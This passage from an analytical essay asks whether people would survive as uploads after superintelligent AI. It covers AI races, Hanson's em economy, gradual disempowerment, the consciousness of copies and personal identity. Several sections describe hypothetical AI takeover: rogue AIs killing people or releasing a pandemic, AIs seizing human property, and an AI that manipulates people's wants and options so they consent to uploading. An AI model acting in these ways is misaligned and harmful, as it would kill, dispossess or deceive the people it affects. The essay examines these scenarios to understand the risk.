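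The delays that Greenblatt considered negligible for a single AI could be disastrous in a race. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double at a steady rate, and one of them pauses to save people. The table shows how far ahead the other would be afterwards, given the delays that follow from Greenblatt's figures.

| Doubling time | Rival's lead after a 44-hour pause for scanning | Rival's lead after a one-month pause for shelters |
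|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.3 percent larger | 6 percent larger |
| One month | 4 percent larger | Twice as large |
| One week | 20 percent larger | 20 times as large |
| Twelve hours | 13 times as large | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> times as large |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a self-sufficient robot economy might double in about a year at first, perhaps in a few weeks later on, and conceivably every twelve hours in the end. If it doubled about once a month, an AI that cared moderately about people might accept a 4 percent disadvantage to scan them, but refuse to let its rival become twice as large. Such a race could leave copies of people but no bodies. If the economy doubled every twelve hours, an AI that stopped even to scan people would probably lose the race.

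The AIs could avoid this if they all agreed to pause for the same length of time, but each would have to verify that the others had stopped. An AI that was merely slow to expand would not protect people. Greenblatt notes that if some AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

People might also die long before any AI had enough robots to collect their brains. Greenblatt warns that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one will benefit from causing mass death, for instance by releasing a pandemic. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits until it has no rival and its robots are everywhere before it kills people. An AI that feared its rivals might kill people much sooner, and most of their brains would decay before anyone could scan them.

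## How bodies could disappear without an attack

Human bodies could also disappear because people could no longer afford to keep them, or because people agreed to give them up. The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of the economic pressure in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls an upload an "em", short for emulation. He describes a world in which companies can run uploads cheaply and nobody has yet built any other AI as capable as a person.

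In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would quickly have to retire, although as a group they would be rich and getting richer. The uploads would crowd into a few dense cities and typically think roughly 1,000 times faster than people. This era might last only a year or two, and Hanson says he doesn't know what would follow. His argument explains how people could lose the means to support their bodies, though he doesn't forecast the end of human bodies.

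### Wages when workers can copy themselves

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might accept if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could borrow money to buy its computer and repay the loan from its wages. If even a few uploaded lawyers reasoned this way and nobody stopped them, they would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

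In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage is the cost of the computer, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the job. Suppose the computer costs $2 an hour, training one lawyer costs $5 million, each copy works for 50,000 hours, and the extra is 50 cents an hour.

| Copies of the trained lawyer | Computer | Training | Extra | Hourly wage |
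|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $100.00 | $0.50 | $102.50 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| 10,000 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $2.51 |

A human who needs $20,000 a year and works 2,000 hours has to earn $10 an hour. A hundred copies of an upload would threaten that person's livelihood, though a single upload would not. The $2 figure assumes that the computer runs only while the upload is working. An upload that rested 16 hours after every 8 hours of work would use three times as much computing for each hour worked. Hanson therefore expects most workers to be short-lived copies that do one job and then end or retire to a slower speed.

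Early uploads would be much more expensive. A level 4 upload on 2026 chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour comes to $70 an hour for electricity alone. Uploads might replace surgeons and senior lawyers at that price, but most people's wages would be safe until computers improved.

People who owned part of the new economy could live without wages. Hanson thinks it might double every month, and $10,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $41 million in a year. He told io9 that people who owned nothing might or might not receive charity, and that the charity might focus on offering them a chance to become uploads. Once running an upload costs less than feeding and housing a person, a donor with a fixed budget could support more people as uploads.

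Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, argued with him about the book on Econlib (2016). Caplan put the chance of the economy doubling every month at about one in a million, even if uploads existed, because a faster economy runs into more bottlenecks. If he is right, retired humans would be worse off than Hanson suggests, because copying could still push human wages down but modest savings would no longer make people rich.

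### Whether people could keep their property

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thought Hanson was too optimistic about humans being able to live on their investments. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he argues that uploads that clever should be able to find a way to take all the humans' income, and that biological humans would then go extinct unless the uploads chose to support them.

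Hanson had answered a similar worry in 1994 by asking why short people don't get together one night and kill all the tall people. He said they would have to wonder which group was next, and some of their best friends are tall. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes, he hopes uploads would be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both relied on connected legal, financial and political systems and still had social ties.

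The world he described in 2016 doesn't fit that advice very well. The uploads live in their own cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a person who takes a minute to answer a question seems silent for almost 17 hours. Delays like this would probably end friendships between uploads and humans, though the two groups could still share banks and courts.

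Caplan made a related objection that a small risk would add up over time. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 percent. That figure requires roughly 100 generations in a year. If uploads ran 1,000 times faster than people and a new generation came every 30 of their years, there would be about 33 generations, and the chance would be about 15 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry.

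Uploads might also take the money legally. Where everyone has one vote, a group that can copy itself can outvote everyone else and tax their investments. Copying could also drain a shared welfare fund. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, includes his argument that if every new mind draws on a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources limit it. A fund of $80 trillion a year gives eight billion people $10,000 each. If eight trillion uploads join them, each share falls to about $10 a year, which might run an upload for a few hours but wouldn't keep a person alive for long. Bostrom would avoid this by making parents pay for their offspring from their own resources.

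### What competition would do to the uploads

In Hanson's 1994 account, falling wages also change what the workers are like. Lenders prefer uploads who will work hard for little pay, so those uploads make more copies of themselves and their values spread. He expected evolution to favour uploads who spent money on leisure only when it made them more productive in the long run, and who didn't much mind one of their copies being shut down.

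Bostrom took this further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which describes two ways a population of intelligent beings could keep growing while losing what we value in it. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software that does each task better. Eventually the parts might work together efficiently without any conscious mind among them. In the other, the minds may still be conscious, but they no longer play, joke, dance or make art, because minds that did so were outcompeted by minds that spent their time working.

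A small but lasting difference in spending can make one group much larger than another. Suppose one family of uploads reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another spends some of its income on enjoyment and grows by 9 percent. If they start out equal, the first is about 96 times as large after 500 years. For uploads running 1,000 times faster than people, those 500 years take six months.

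The second family is richer than ever in absolute terms, so this is a disaster only if the first family can take what it owns or outbid it for everything it needs. Bostrom doubted that people could rely on being protected from this under unrestrained competition. He argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of minds did well. Such a policy would require what he calls a singleton, a decision-making body with no equal or superior. *AI 2027* includes a singleton called Consensus-1, and this example suggests that ending competition is safe only if the body that ends it has good values.

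### If other AI arrives before uploads

Hanson's scenario depends on uploads arriving before other human-level AI. He told io9 that he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, and they typically said five to ten percent of the way to human abilities. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

The assumption that emulated human minds would arrive before other advanced AI now looks wrong. By 2026, AI systems were out-arguing championship debaters in typed conversation, while nobody had convincingly emulated even a worm. A superintelligence might speed up work on emulation, but the emulations would still come after it.

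The wage argument doesn't need uploads, however. Hanson had applied it to machine intelligence in general in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first machines make human workers more productive and wages rise, but once the machines can do most jobs themselves, wages can fall. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the case with a standard model of production:

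*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>a</sup> × *K*<sup>b</sup> × *W*<sup>c</sup>

Suppose output is *Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, or *aY*/*L*. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI multiplies labour and capital by 100. Land stays the same, so output grows only 63-fold and the wage falls by 37 percent. A worker who earned $50,000 now earns about $31,500, while the rent on a plot of land is 63 times what it was.

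Better technology could make up for this. In the example, *A* would have to rise by about 58 percent to keep wages level, and Barnett thinks wages might hold steady or even rise for many years. But he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits, while the number of AIs keeps growing. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100.

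Barnett stresses that he isn't predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But he also says that if owners can use a field for computers, its price will depend on what the computers earn, and food could become expensive for anyone who has only wages.

Hanson's reasons for expecting uploads to respect property are harder to apply to other AIs. An upload of a lawyer would still have the lawyer's sister and pension, and perhaps her respect for contracts. Other AIs might use the same courts and banks, but they wouldn't have human relatives and might not share human motives.

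In Hanson's scenario, investors pay to scan people because uploads are the best workers available. If other AI can already do the work for less, others would have little economic reason to copy people. Economic pressure could still leave many people unable to support their bodies, and people might still upload themselves for pleasure, for a longer life or to reduce their living costs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a broader version of the danger, without assuming that any AI tries to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well while ignoring what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might come to neglect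 its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do, because it hardly depends on their taxes.

Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and the winner has more money to spend on influencing the law. People might notice and object, but by then they would have less bargaining power.

This strengthens Baum's objection, because investments are worth something only while courts enforce the owners' claims. Owners could lose them without any theft if institutions gradually stopped protecting them. But people would begin this process with nearly all the votes and property, and AI that worked for them could help them defend both. The argument is strongest if people give up control before they realise they need it. It also explains only why society might stop supporting bodies, not why it would preserve minds, since a society that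 no longer cared what people wanted would have little reason to do so.

### Persuading people to upload

An AI that wanted to upload people might get them to ask for it. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story published online under the pen name Iceman, is about an AI that runs a *My Little Pony* computer game and whose goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. Its programmer has forbidden it to upload anyone without their consent.

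The AI can satisfy people much more reliably in a virtual world it controls, so it seeks their consent to uploading, which destroys the brain. It has learned from the game what each player wants, and it offers an endless life among friends suited to that player. As more people leave, the jobs and services that depended on them disappear, and life gets worse for everyone who stays. The AI eventually takes the Earth apart to build more computers.

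In Bostrom's example of the endless minute of bliss, the AI's makers forgot to rule out a terrible outcome. Iceman's programmer included the obvious safeguard, a rule that people must consent to being uploaded, and the AI obeys it. But the rule covers only what people say at the moment of uploading, so the AI can still influence what they want and what their alternatives are.

When some people upload, others may also follow without further persuasion. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, one person wants to upload regardless of what the others do, a second will upload once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 will upload, even though the other 99 would have stayed if the first person had stayed. An AI that knew this would need to persuade only one person, and every upload after that would be voluntary.

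The best evidence on whether AI is this persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

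The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than that. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

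Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it argued. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Someone deciding whether to upload would depend heavily on claims they couldn't check, such as whether people who had already uploaded were happy.

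The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The humans' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating.

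This would be reassuring if people had to confirm their choice after several months without talking to the AI. It is much less reassuring for an operation that destroys the brain, because the person only has to stay persuaded until the scan begins. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive AI every day, as the players in Iceman's story do.

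Still, giving up one's body is a much bigger decision than giving away part of £1. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the policies they discussed mattered far less to them than their own survival would. Someone considering uploading could also ask family, doctors or priests, whom they might trust more than an AI. The experiments make it plausible that a superintelligence could persuade many people to upload, but they give no way to estimate how many.

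### Whether the choice would be free

An AI could rely less on arguments if it controlled people's alternatives. In 2025, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research described a scenario in which an AI has manoeuvred people into choosing between dying, living at some basic standard, and uploading to live perhaps a thousand times better. The commenter thought most people would choose uploading on reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best" because most people, given their present beliefs, would probably consider uploading closer to death than to survival.

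Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would accept it on reflection. He agreed that some of these cases were messy, particularly when an AI uploads people without asking because it knows they will approve later. But he said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates. He thought an AI with some concern for people could naturally exempt those who regarded uploading as death, unless it had no better option to offer them.

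By Greenblatt's figures, an AI could eventually keep people in comfort with a negligible share of its resources, so it could nearly always offer them something better than a bare shelter. If a bare shelter were the only alternative it offered to uploading, the choice to upload would be weak evidence of what people want. In Hanson's economy, nobody designs the alternatives. Someone who uploads because they can't pay for food is under just as much pressure, but there may be no one who could have offered them more.

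A fairer test would offer people the same comfort, safety and lifespan in a body, as far as medicine allowed, and see who still wanted to upload. Many might, since a body can't be backed up. Others would refuse on any terms. Another commenter on the notes bet that a significant part of the population, including many religious people, would find uploading more frightening than death. If the AI respected their refusal, human bodies would last as long as these people kept having children who also refused.

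## Whether the copies would be conscious

A running copy might behave exactly like the person it came from and feel nothing. If every copy were like that, human experience would end with the last human body, even though copies of eight billion people went on talking and working in a datacentre. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit from them.

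If the copies do have feelings, assuming that they don't would be just as serious a mistake, because an AI's experiments on them would be mind crime.

Most writers on the subject follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who called a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. Functionalists think a mind depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of, so they expect a faithful running copy to be conscious. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computer program lacks, so they expect the copy not to be conscious.

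### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that uploads would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who published it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and applied it to uploading in *Mind Uploading* (2014).

1. An electronic part can do any neuron's job, sending the same signals the neuron would have sent in every situation.
2. If such parts replace a person's neurons one at a time, the person's behaviour never changes, and they go on saying that they are conscious.
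3. Meanwhile their experience must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. It does not fade.
6. So it stays, and the fully electronic brain is conscious.

A good enough upload has the same organisation as that electronic brain. Chalmers concludes that it would be conscious too, whatever method produced it.

He openly assumes the first premise, which would be false if neurons did something that no computer could calculate. Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doubts that a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware makes sense, because two systems can only be more or less alike in what they do. Even if a chip sends the right signals, the fine timing of its internal processes will differ from that of a cell's.

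The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several examples of why neurons would be hard to replace with artificial parts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, and a chip would have to reproduce that firing even though it doesn't need the protection.

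These examples show that a duplicate would need a lot of detail, but an emulation could include some of it. An emulation at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 would track chemical concentrations. People also remain conscious when they lose neurons or drink coffee, so brains tolerate a good deal of disturbance. Godfrey-Smith's point about degrees is harder to answer. If no copy is a perfect duplicate, we need to know which similarities matter for consciousness, and we can't learn that from the replacement argument. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's conclusion is even compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells could have the right organisation.

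Chalmers argues against a sudden loss of consciousness by dividing the replacement into smaller steps. If experience disappeared when one part was replaced, a surgeon could replace that part in ten smaller steps, and then divide the decisive step again. Eventually, a single neuron or a fragment of one would make the difference between a full mental life and none. Some theories allow this. Integrated information theory counts only the most integrated of several overlapping systems as conscious, so a tiny change could in principle make a small region of the brain count in place of the whole. That would be very odd, but Chalmers's argument against it rests mainly on that oddness.

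Most of the dispute is about whether experience would fade as the brain's material is replaced. If it did, a person halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind works properly could be so wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Ned Block replies that this begs the question, because if the material matters, experience will change as the material does, and the person may not notice.

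Real patients can be badly wrong about what they experience. In Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, and doctors can trace the false belief to the damage. The half-replaced person's mistake is much stranger because nothing has gone wrong with their reasoning.

Still, someone who would not trust a fully electronic brain's claim to be conscious has no obvious reason to trust the same claim from a half-electronic one. Mogensen looks for a way to avoid the strange mistake. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it works as a whole. A person might then go from conscious to unconscious through a period when there is no definite answer about whether they are conscious, without ever having a clear but impoverished experience that they misdescribe.

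Chalmers uses a related thought experiment to argue that the copy's experiences would also be of the same kind as the original's. A switch passes control of a person back and forth between their brain and an electronic duplicate. If the brain produced an experience of red where the duplicate produced blue, the colour would change with every press, and the person would never notice. He thinks this is too implausible. The argument faces the same objections, since it also assumes that an exact duplicate is possible and that people would notice a large change in their experience.

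The replacement argument is most convincing to people who have no firm view. It shows that if uploads are not conscious, either exact replacement is impossible or people could lose all their experience without showing any sign of it. Biological naturalists can accept one or the other.

### Simulated storms and simulated computers

The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind does not produce a mind, just as simulating a fire does not produce heat. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese running this program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with the valves standing for synapses. The system gives the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. In his view,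 the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's signals but not its power to cause mental states.

Searle thought a machine might be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain as well as its pattern of activity. An upload on a computer would not meet this condition, however detailed its model of the brain was.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, and a simulated calculator really adds. A simulation preserves properties that depend only on organisation, but not those that depend on the material. Searle's comparison assumes, without showing, that consciousness depends on the material, as wetness does. His example of the water pipes is also weak evidence, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a system with hundreds of trillions of valves.

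Seth points out that anyone who says a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it is assuming that the simulated person can feel something.

### When the hardware matters

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, we can learn almost nothing about whether a computer is conscious from the program it runs. The theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. It measures consciousness, roughly, by how much of that structure would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. A network where signals flow only forwards can always be cut without losing any of it, so the network has no consciousness, whereas a brain, which is full of loops, has a great deal.

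A conventional computer handles a few things at a time and moves results in and out of memory, so its physical parts affect one another very little in this sense. Findlay and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple computer that exactly simulated another small system, and concluded that two systems can be functionally equivalent and still differ in experience. On this theory, eight billion uploads running on today's chips would feel almost nothing, but they might be conscious on hardware whose physical wiring had feedback loops like a brain's.

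The theory therefore distinguishes between two procedures that Chalmers treats alike. In his account, the electronic parts can either sit where the neurons were or send their signals to a computer elsewhere. Chips in the neurons' positions might preserve the brain's loops, but moving all the processing to a conventional computer would destroy them.

Many researchers reject the theory, and more than a hundred signed an open letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could score higher than a human brain on the theory's measure of consciousness while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted this result. Anyone who finds the result absurd has little reason to trust the theory's conclusion that uploads are not conscious.

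### Seth's case for living tissue

Seth defines biological naturalism as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He first argues against the idea that a brain runs something like software. Engineers design computers to have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom said an emulation would need. Brains evolved without any pressure to keep their levels separate, so they may lack that separation.

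One of his examples is Adrian Thompson's use of a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on how close their components were to the power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. A copy of such a circuit's wiring diagram would leave out part of what made it work, but anyone who ran the copy would soon find this out because it would behave differently. The example shows that a copy may need to include more than the wiring, but it gives no reason to think that a copy with all the right behaviour would be missing an experience.

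Seth also argues from energy use. Ordinary software can outlast the machine it runs on because computers constantly correct errors, which takes power. Brains use so little power that he doubts they work this way. If brains compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that carries them out, which Hinton calls "mortal computation". A computer could still simulate these processes by using more energy, but Seth leaves open whether that would be enough for consciousness.

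Timing might matter as well. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports Seth's argument that an algorithm needs only the right sequence of steps, whereas a brain works in continuous time. If sequence is enough, an upload computed at one step per century would have the same experiences as one running at normal speed. Many people who think uploads could be conscious are reluctant to accept that implication.

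Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes guesses about the body, and he thinks these serve mainly to keep the body alive, and that moods and emotions are how this regulation feels. Cells also constantly repair themselves and rebuild their own parts, a property called autopoiesis, so he sees no clear level at which staying alive stops and thinking begins. An upload has nothing comparable at stake, because an AI can pause it for a thousand years and restart it, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart.

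Seth says this position "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he allows that a machine could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive.

Many of the researchers who replied to the article found the same gap in its argument. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post that discusses several replies, reports Leonard Dung's reconstruction of the argument, in which Seth must show that only living things can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Dung thinks Seth gives no good reason for the second claim. Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast regulate themselves too, and that people digest food and fight infections without any experience of doing so. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that only living things can have the feature, since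 a robot could maintain and rebuild itself.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner describes a dilemma for biological naturalists. If they name a specific property of life, engineers may soon build it into a machine. If they choose a new property each time that happens, they are only naming whatever machines still lack. Kleiner suggests defining the view as the claim that no formal description captures what makes an organism conscious. An emulation is a formal description that a computer carries out, so under this definition its design could never guarantee that it felt anything. But the definition gives no reason to believe the view is true.

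Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts biological naturalism but rejects part of Seth's argument for it, the idea that living things act mainly to reduce surprise. A male funnel-web spider can sit in his den for decades, where little surprises him, but he has to leave it to mate. Godfrey-Smith thinks prediction serves action, not the other way round. Supporters of biological naturalism therefore disagree about which part of being alive matters for consciousness, which makes it hard to say what an upload would be missing. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, draws on work with hybrids of living and engineered material and casts doubt on whether anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

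In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. According to the first, computers cannot achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires. An AI could test this version by building uploads and seeing whether they could do everything people can. According to the second, an upload could match a person in every broad ability and still feel nothing, and no test of its abilities would show this.

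### An argument that uploading makes no sense

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, go further than Seth and call uploading incoherent. As idealists, they hold that experience is the basic stuff of reality and that matter is how experience appears from outside. They compare reality to an ocean and each conscious subject to a whirlpool in it. They argue that only autopoiesis, the self-production of a living body, can keep the whirlpool distinct from the surrounding water, and conclude that such a body is what a subject looks like to others.

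On this view, a brain scan records the appearance of a mind, not the mind itself. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that a person's behaviour might stay completely normal throughout gradual replacement, but they expect the person's thoughts to feel increasingly mechanical or foreign until experience stops.

They offer artificial limbs as a modest parallel. New users usually find a prosthesis unnatural, and one described it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But those users could say that it felt wrong, whereas the person in Chalmers's case reports nothing unusual, because every replacement part sends exactly the signals the original would have sent. A prosthesis also lacks most of a real limb's nerve connections, so it may feel strange for that reason and not because it is dead matter.

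Their conclusion follows only if experience is basic and self-production marks out a subject. They argue for this mainly by claiming that physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, cannot explain experience and that idealism is simpler. But idealists still have to explain why there are separate subjects at all. By their criterion, an AI's robot economy that mined its own materials, built its own parts and maintained its own borders might also come closer to being a subject than any of the uploads inside it.

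### What philosophers and scientists believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, received responses from 1,785 philosophers, though not everyone answered every question. About 33 percent accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than for any rival theory. About 39 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 3 percent thought this of the systems of the time. According to the blog post on Seth's article, functionalism is broader than the view that computation is enough for consciousness, so at most a third can support that narrower view.

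Many consciousness researchers seem willing to accept that machines could be conscious. Francken and colleagues (2022) surveyed 166 people at two meetings of the field's main scientific association, and about two-thirds thought machines definitely or probably could be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 experts, many of whom study digital minds, whether a computer could in principle have experiences. The median answer was a 90 percent chance. That figure is probably higher than it would be among researchers in general, because people who doubt that digital minds are possible are less likely to study them.

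These percentages are about machines in general. Someone who doubts that a chatbot could feel anything might think differently about a detailed emulation of a human brain, which has far more in common with the one kind of system we know to be conscious. A biological naturalist would see little difference between the chatbot and the emulation.

### Whether a superintelligence could find out

Scientists study consciousness largely by comparing what people report with their brain activity. A superintelligence could do this much better than we can. With enough living volunteers, it might work out exactly which brain processes accompany experience and rule out many of today's theories.

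The AI would have more trouble extending the result to copies. Suppose it replaced half of someone's visual cortex with electronics and asked them to compare the two sides of their visual field. If the replacement were exact, they would report no difference, even if one side had gone dark. If they did report a difference, the AI would learn that the replacement was not exact. In either case, the AI would not learn whether an exact replacement feels anything, though a functionalist would say there is nothing further to learn.

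Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies machine minds, has proposed testing whether an AI that has never encountered human talk about consciousness develops the idea by itself. The test would not work for uploads, because they would remember a lifetime of such talk. As Chalmers says, there is no "consciousness meter". He expects most people would stop doubting that uploads are conscious once their friends and relatives had partly electronic brains and seemed perfectly normal. He is predicting what would persuade people, and a superintelligence might reasonably want better evidence.

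Seth is more hopeful about science. He thinks that as researchers get better at explaining, predicting and controlling features of experience, the mystery may dissolve, as the mystery of life did when biologists learned how organisms work. A superintelligence might finish that work quickly, or find an argument no human has thought of, but only if it cared about the answer.

### Whether an indifferent AI would preserve consciousness

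If functionalism is true, an AI that ran faithful copies of human minds for any reason would make conscious ones, even if consciousness was not its goal. On the other views, it would have to use special hardware or build something alive to make the copies conscious.

| View | Faithful upload on ordinary chips | Faithful upload on brain-like hardware | Program that only imitates the person |
|---|---|---|---|
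| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious | Not necessarily |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Possibly conscious | Depends on the hardware |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not conscious | More plausible if the hardware is lifelike | Not conscious |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica's idealism | Not conscious | Not conscious unless it produces itself | Not conscious |

An indifferent AI would choose its hardware for speed and energy use. If brain-like machines turned out to be the most efficient, its uploads might be conscious by luck. It would have no reason to give up even a little efficiency for experiences it didn't value.

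Even if functionalism is true, the copies might not stay conscious. Chalmers's argument covers copies that keep the brain's internal organisation. An AI that needed only a person's answers could take shortcuts, such as storing common responses and merging processes that gave the same results. Seth thinks engineers could build many of the useful functions we associate with consciousness in systems that work so differently from us that they are unlikely to have experiences. He recommends this to avoid creating minds that suffer. An AI trying to save computing power might rebuild conscious copies of people in this way, and their behaviour would not reveal the change.

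Whether a superintelligent AI kept the internal workings of human brains intact when it copied them would depend on why it wanted the copies. An AI that wanted to study human brains would have some reason to do so, but an AI whose goal was to hear people say they were satisfied would not. An AI that sold copies to aliens might have to preserve whatever the buyers could check.

An AI that cared about people for their own sake would want to know whether their copies felt anything. If it remained unsure, it would have a strong reason to leave people in their bodies, because Greenblatt estimates that it would lose very little by doing so. So the AIs most likely to keep only copies are those least likely to mind if the copies feel nothing.

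## Whether a copied person has survived

Even if every running copy is conscious, the people whose brains the AI scanned could all be dead. The copies would then be new people who remember the originals' lives. Chalmers thinks a faithful upload would be conscious, but he doesn't think this settles whether it would be the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of his would have the same conscious states as he does, but killing him and sparing the twin would still end his life. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

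### When the original is still alive

Chalmers's argument that uploading is death begins with a scan that leaves the brain intact. Suppose someone uploaded a man called Dave this way yesterday. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on a computer. Both remember buying Dave's house, but most people would think it belongs to BioDave, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

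1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So after destructive scanning, DigiDave is not Dave.

DigiDave runs on the same computer, from the same scan, and has the same thoughts whether or not Dave's brain is destroyed. If Dave wasn't in the computer while his brain was alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would put him there.

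Some philosophers think that whether the digital copy, DigiDave, is Dave depends on whether the biological original, BioDave, is still alive. According to closest-continuer theories, people survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That is BioDave for as long as he lives, and DigiDave if BioDave dies. Chalmers notes that this makes survival depend on facts outside the person. DigiDave couldn't tell whether he was Dave without finding out whether BioDave was still alive.

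An optimist could also insist that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they must be the same person, even though one could be asleep while the other was awake and in pain.

### What survival might consist of

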